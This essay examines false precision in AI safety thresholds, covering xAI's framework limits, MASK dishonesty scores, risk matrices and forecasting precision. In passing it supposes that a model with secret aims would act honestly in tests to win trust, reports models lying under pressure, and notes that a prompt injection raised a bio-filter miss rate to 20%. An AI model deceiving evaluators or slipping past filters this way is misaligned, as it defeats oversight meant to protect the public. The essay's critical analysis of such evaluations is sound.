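xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework in February 2025 with example thresholds for several tests, such as 15% on a virology test on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%. The draft's rationale was simple: safeguards are adequate only if the model's scores stay within the stated thresholds.

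The final framework, which xAI (2025) released that August, set two limits on behaviour but no thresholds for dangerous abilities. To be fit for release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI said it used public benchmarks to measure safety transparently, and conceded that sound, realistic tests are hard to build. It gave no reason for the exact figures.

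xAI (2025) kept the two limits in a December revision. Neither is in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, in which xAI (2026) relies on risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

### Four ways to be falsely precise about a tier

**A sharp cut-off can hide the noise in a score.** In November 2025, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported a 49% dishonesty rate on MASK's 1,000 questions for the version of the model that reasons before it answers. This was just under the 50% limit. If the questions are independent, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of 46% to 52%, and there is about a one-in-four chance that the true rate is over the limit. Reporting only that the model passed would make the result seem much clearer than it was.

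A rule has to set its limit somewhere, so an exact limit, like a speed limit, isn't falsely precise in itself. The false precision comes from treating 49% and 51% as different amounts of danger. A safety margin based on how harmful each kind of error would be avoids most of this problem.

**An exact threshold can rest on a test only loosely tied to harm.** In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model's answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says when asked neutrally. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, objects that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The test measures whether a model will lie for the person instructing it. A model with secret aims would have a strong reason to be honest in a test,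 so that people would trust it.

That objection is right, and a larger test wouldn't resolve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of models are dangerously misaligned, and that 40% of the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones would fail the MASK limit. A model that passes would then have a 0.86% chance of being dangerous, down from 1%. That chance would still be 0.86% if xAI used a million questions and measured dishonesty almost perfectly.

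The figure also depends on how the company grades the answers. By August 2026, xAI was using a corrected version of MASK that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 1.9%. The correction is sensible, given questions like the one about mammoths, but it would make a 50% limit almost impossible to exceed.

**Arithmetic on ordinal ratings.** Ordinal ratings show order but not distance, like first, second and third place in a race. Many organisations nevertheless rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Suppose a likelihood of 1 means 0.01%, a severity of 1 means 10 deaths, and each further step on either scale is ten times as large.

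| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (0.01%) | 5 (100,000 deaths) | 5 | 10 |
| B | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (1,000 deaths) | 6 | 1 |

Risk B gets the higher score, although risk A has ten times the expected harm. Adding the ratings would give the right order here, but only because each step on either scale multiplies the likelihood or harm by the same factor. If the steps are labels such as "rare", "unlikely" and "possible", arithmetic on them is meaningless.

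**The usual interval covers only sampling error.** xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives a MASK dishonesty rate of 47% for the model with reasoning turned on, and the usual calculation gives an interval of 44% to 50%. With reasoning turned off, the rate was 63%. When xAI added a short instruction to be truthful, the rates fell to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. Changing the settings therefore put the same model on both sides of the limit and moved the rate by much more than the width of the interval.

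If the choice of settings contributes a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and sampling contributes 1.6, the combined standard deviation is 10.1. Using ten times as many questions would reduce it only to 10.0.

The other limit had a similar problem. In tests for Grok 4.1, xAI's input filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions, but it missed 20% when testers added a prompt injection, text meant to mislead the filter. The framework's limit of 1 in 20 lies between these figures, and xAI didn't specify whether attacks counted. (A question that gets past the filter isn't necessarily answered, since the model may still refuse.)

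An uncertainty interval also doesn't account for plain mistakes in running a test. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that the refusal rates in its earlier model cards came only from English prompts, although the test was supposed to cover six languages. The card for Grok 4 Fast had reported 0.00 as the share of harmful requests the model answered. For Grok 4.1, with all the languages included, xAI reported 0.05 and 0.07. The models differ, so the error may not explain the whole change, but the earlier test didn't justify reporting the share to two decimal places.

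### What goes wrong in a risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other, and a rating in each cell. The European code of practice lets developers express their estimates this way. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, analyzes these grids mathematically and finds weaknesses in them.

Here is a small matrix for deaths from AI misuse in a year:

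| Likelihood | Under 1,000 deaths | 1,000 to 100,000 deaths | Over 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

The ratings can rank a risk with less expected harm above one with more. A 0.9% chance of 90,000 deaths is an expected harm of 810 deaths, and a 1.1% chance of 1,100 deaths is an expected harm of about 12. The first risk is rated Low and the second Medium, although the first has 67 times the expected harm. This happens because the first risk is near the top of its probability and severity bands, while the second is near the bottom of both of its bands.

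Risks with the same rating can differ even more. A 0.01% chance of 10 deaths is also rated Low, but its expected harm is 0.001 deaths, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 810. Cox calls this range compression. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases fewer than one in ten.

The worst case is when severe risks tend to be less likely than mild ones. Cox shows that a matrix can then do worse than ranking risks at random. As an example, put likelihood and severity each on a scale from 0 to 1 and split both scales at 0.5. A risk is Low if both values are in the lower half, Medium if one is in the upper half, and High if both are. Suppose that the two values always add up to 0.75:

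| Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |

Every risk rated Low is larger than every risk rated Medium, so setting priorities at random would work better than using the ratings. This matters for AI because its worst outcomes are generally thought to be less likely than its minor ones.

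Cox also considered three requirements for a risk matrix: every top-rated risk must be larger than every bottom-rated one, a small change in a risk must never move it straight from the bottom rating to the top, and cells with similar risks must get the same rating. If a matrix has at least three rows and three columns and its bands start at zero, it can meet these requirements only by giving the lowest rating to everything in the lowest band of likelihood, however severe. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would get the same rating as a one-in-a-million chance of a minor data leak.

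Finer bands help with some of this. If the rating is the sum of the two band numbers and every band covers a factor of ten, a risk can be rated above another that has up to ten times its expected harm. If every band covers a factor of two, the lower-rated risk can have at most twice the expected harm of the higher-rated one.

But an assessor has to know which band a risk belongs in. If the 90% interval for a likelihood runs from 0.01% to 2%, it spans a factor of 200 and touches at least eight of the twofold bands, so the finer matrix only adds false precision. A finer matrix also doesn't help with an open-ended top band, where 100,001 deaths and eight billion get the same severity, or with an event that could kill either a hundred people or a million. And even a fine-grained rating doesn't show how much a safeguard would reduce the risk or what it would cost. Cox considers both essential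 for deciding where to spend money.

### What vagueness costs

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost by avoiding numbers, as a developer might decide to do given these problems. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. They rounded the forecasts into a few broad categories, such as the seven bands that American intelligence analysts use, and scored them again.

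Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. For forecasters as a group, the average loss in accuracy was about 1% with seven bands and roughly 30% with two, equivalent to "likely" and "unlikely". Superforecasters lost several percent even with seven bands. Friedman and colleagues found that the result didn't depend on extreme forecasts, short time horizons or a particular scoring method.

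The arithmetic shows why good forecasters lose more. If an event's true probability is p and someone reports r, their expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

p(1 − p) + (p − r)²

The second term is the penalty for rounding. Suppose "likely" counts as 75%. Rounding a forecast of 62% to 75% raises the expected score from 0.236 to 0.253, or 7%. Rounding a forecast of 95% to 75% raises it from 0.048 to 0.088, or 84%. Rounding therefore hurts good forecasters more, because they can justify more confident forecasts.

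The study also shows that a digit can be useful even if nobody can defend it in a single case. For example, a forecaster may be unable to explain why they said 62% instead of 58%, but if events they put at 62% happen more often than events they put at 58%, rounding both to 60% loses information.

The tournament provides little evidence about forecasts of catastrophe. Its questions had known answers within a few years at most, and participants generally worked in whole percentage points, so the data can't show whether anyone can tell 0.1% from 1%. The study is a strong reason to use numbers for forecasts such as next year's cybercrime losses or the chance that a safeguard fails within six months. For the probability of extinction, it is only a reason not to assume that vague wording loses no information.

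### How a vague rating escapes being wrong

Suppose a developer calls 20 separate failures "unlikely" and five of them happen. If "unlikely" meant 5%, the chance of five or more would be about 0.3%, so the estimates were almost certainly too low. If it meant 25%, five is the expected number. The climate panel's scale allows both meanings, so the developer can choose the second one afterwards.

The same thing can happen with tiers. Six days after xAI released its first final framework, its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, far above the limit of 50%. xAI released the model anyway, explaining that the model was meant for coding and that the company didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the limit made no exception for coding models.

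The limit was a poor measure of danger, but because it was a number, anyone could see that xAI had broken it. A year later, xAI reported in the card for Grok 4.6 that the model was below the framework's "safety thresholds" on knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The June 2026 framework gives no figure for any such threshold, so an outsider can't show that the model is over one, whatever it scores. On the virology test, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%, three times the experts' average and more than four times the example threshold in the draft. xAI may still have good reasons to think the model is safe, and an overall judgement is probably a better guide to that than a MASK score.

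Vague limits also make it easier to lower standards without anyone noticing. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives this as one reason for explicit tolerances. It found that several companies' commitments had become weaker or less specific over time, without a clear justification.

### Should governments use probabilities of extinction?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think not. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. A probability of extinction could be part of one only if it came from a sound method, and they consider three:

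- Induction works from past cases, as when an insurer counts car accidents. There are no past cases of extinction by AI, and nothing similar enough to stand in for them.
- Deduction works from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand orbits and impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
- Subjective judgement is what remains. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting figures as guesses that look more scientific than they are.

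A forecaster's good record doesn't justify the third method, they argue, because that record covers much more common events. They also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high, since forecasters are barely penalized for giving a very rare event a 1% probability. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk of extinction is negligible.

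Much of the evidence supports the objection that numerical estimates of the likelihood of AI catastrophe are more precise than the evidence justifies. The public's estimates can change enormously with the answer format and the examples given in the question. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, months of argument hardly brought the estimates of experts and superforecasters closer together.

The most common reply is that every decision implies a probability anyway. Suppose a policy would cost $50 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of harm, roughly a year of the world's output. The policy is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above

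$50 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.5%

A government that rejects the policy is acting as if the probability were below 0.5%, even if it never mentions a number, unless it doubts that the policy would work or objects to it on principle. Refusing to estimate the risk therefore isn't neutral, but this doesn't make anyone's estimate more reliable. The government needs to know whether the risk is above or below 0.5%, and it may have no good way to find out.

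A second reply is that the same argument would also count against preparing for nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Governments prepare for both, though they have no long run of similar cases and no complete theory for either. The blogger Scott Alexander made a related argument a few months earlier in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), which is that a probability doesn't have to convey how much information it is based on. People can sensibly say 50% about a fair coin and also about a question they know nothing about. This is a good defence of using such numbers in conversation. It is less helpful to a legislator, who needs to know how much information there is, but the legislator can also ask for a range.

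The third reply is that adopting only policies that would be worthwhile even at negligible risk relies on the risk being low. Those policies are a good place to start, but a government that adopted no others would do too little if the risk were really 5%.

Whether the numbers are good enough depends on the policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptics gave a 0.12% probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other group gave 20%. If those figures applied to the example, the sceptics would reject the $50 billion policy, because its break-even probability is 0.5%, and the other group would accept it. If the same policy cost $5 billion, the break-even probability would be 0.05%, and both groups would accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about policies whose break-even point falls inside the range of serious estimates, where a government needs better evidence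 or some other justification. For cheaper policies, whose break-even point falls below that range, even a very unreliable estimate can be enough to decide on.

### How many digits or tiers an estimate deserves

An analyst can test for false precision by having a second team repeat the estimate from the same evidence, without seeing the first answer. The headline figure should leave out any digit the two teams would probably disagree on. If the teams would often put the same model in different tiers, the tiers are too narrow. When there is no second team, the analyst can use the widest interval they honestly believe, including the effects of settings, grading and mistakes in the argument.

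| Estimate | Figure from the calculation | How far it could move | Reasonable headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's chance of catastrophe by 2070 | 5.1376% | 1% to 40% with other plausible inputs | About 5% (range 1% to 40%) |
| Speed-up of research at Anthropic | 1.97 | METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 | About 2 |
| Grok 4 Fast's dishonesty on MASK | 47% | 21% to 63% with other settings | 21% to 63%, depending on settings |

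The width of the interval also limits how many tiers the estimates can support. If the probabilities run from one in a million to 1, they span six powers of ten. If a typical 90% interval covers two powers of ten, a factor of 100, the estimates can support about three tiers. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands that each cover a factor of ten for unprecedented events. Six tiers of that width would require estimates accurate to within about a factor of three in either direction.

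The value of another digit also depends on whether it could change a decision. If a developer would hold back a model at a risk above 2%, the decision is the same whether the risk is 0.12% or 0.15%. The extra digit would matter for telling 1.8% from 2.2%, but if the evidence can't supply it, the developer should report that the estimate is too close to the threshold to call.

The tournament results suggest that early rounding loses information, so analysts should round last and keep their unrounded figures for calculations and for checking against events later. They can also publish more detail than the headline gives, as long as the interval is next to it. "0.2%, with a 90% interval of 0.01% to 2%" isn't falsely precise, because the interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. xAI could have reported that Grok 4.1 met the limit, but that sampling error alone left about a one-in-four chance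 that its true rate was above the limit.
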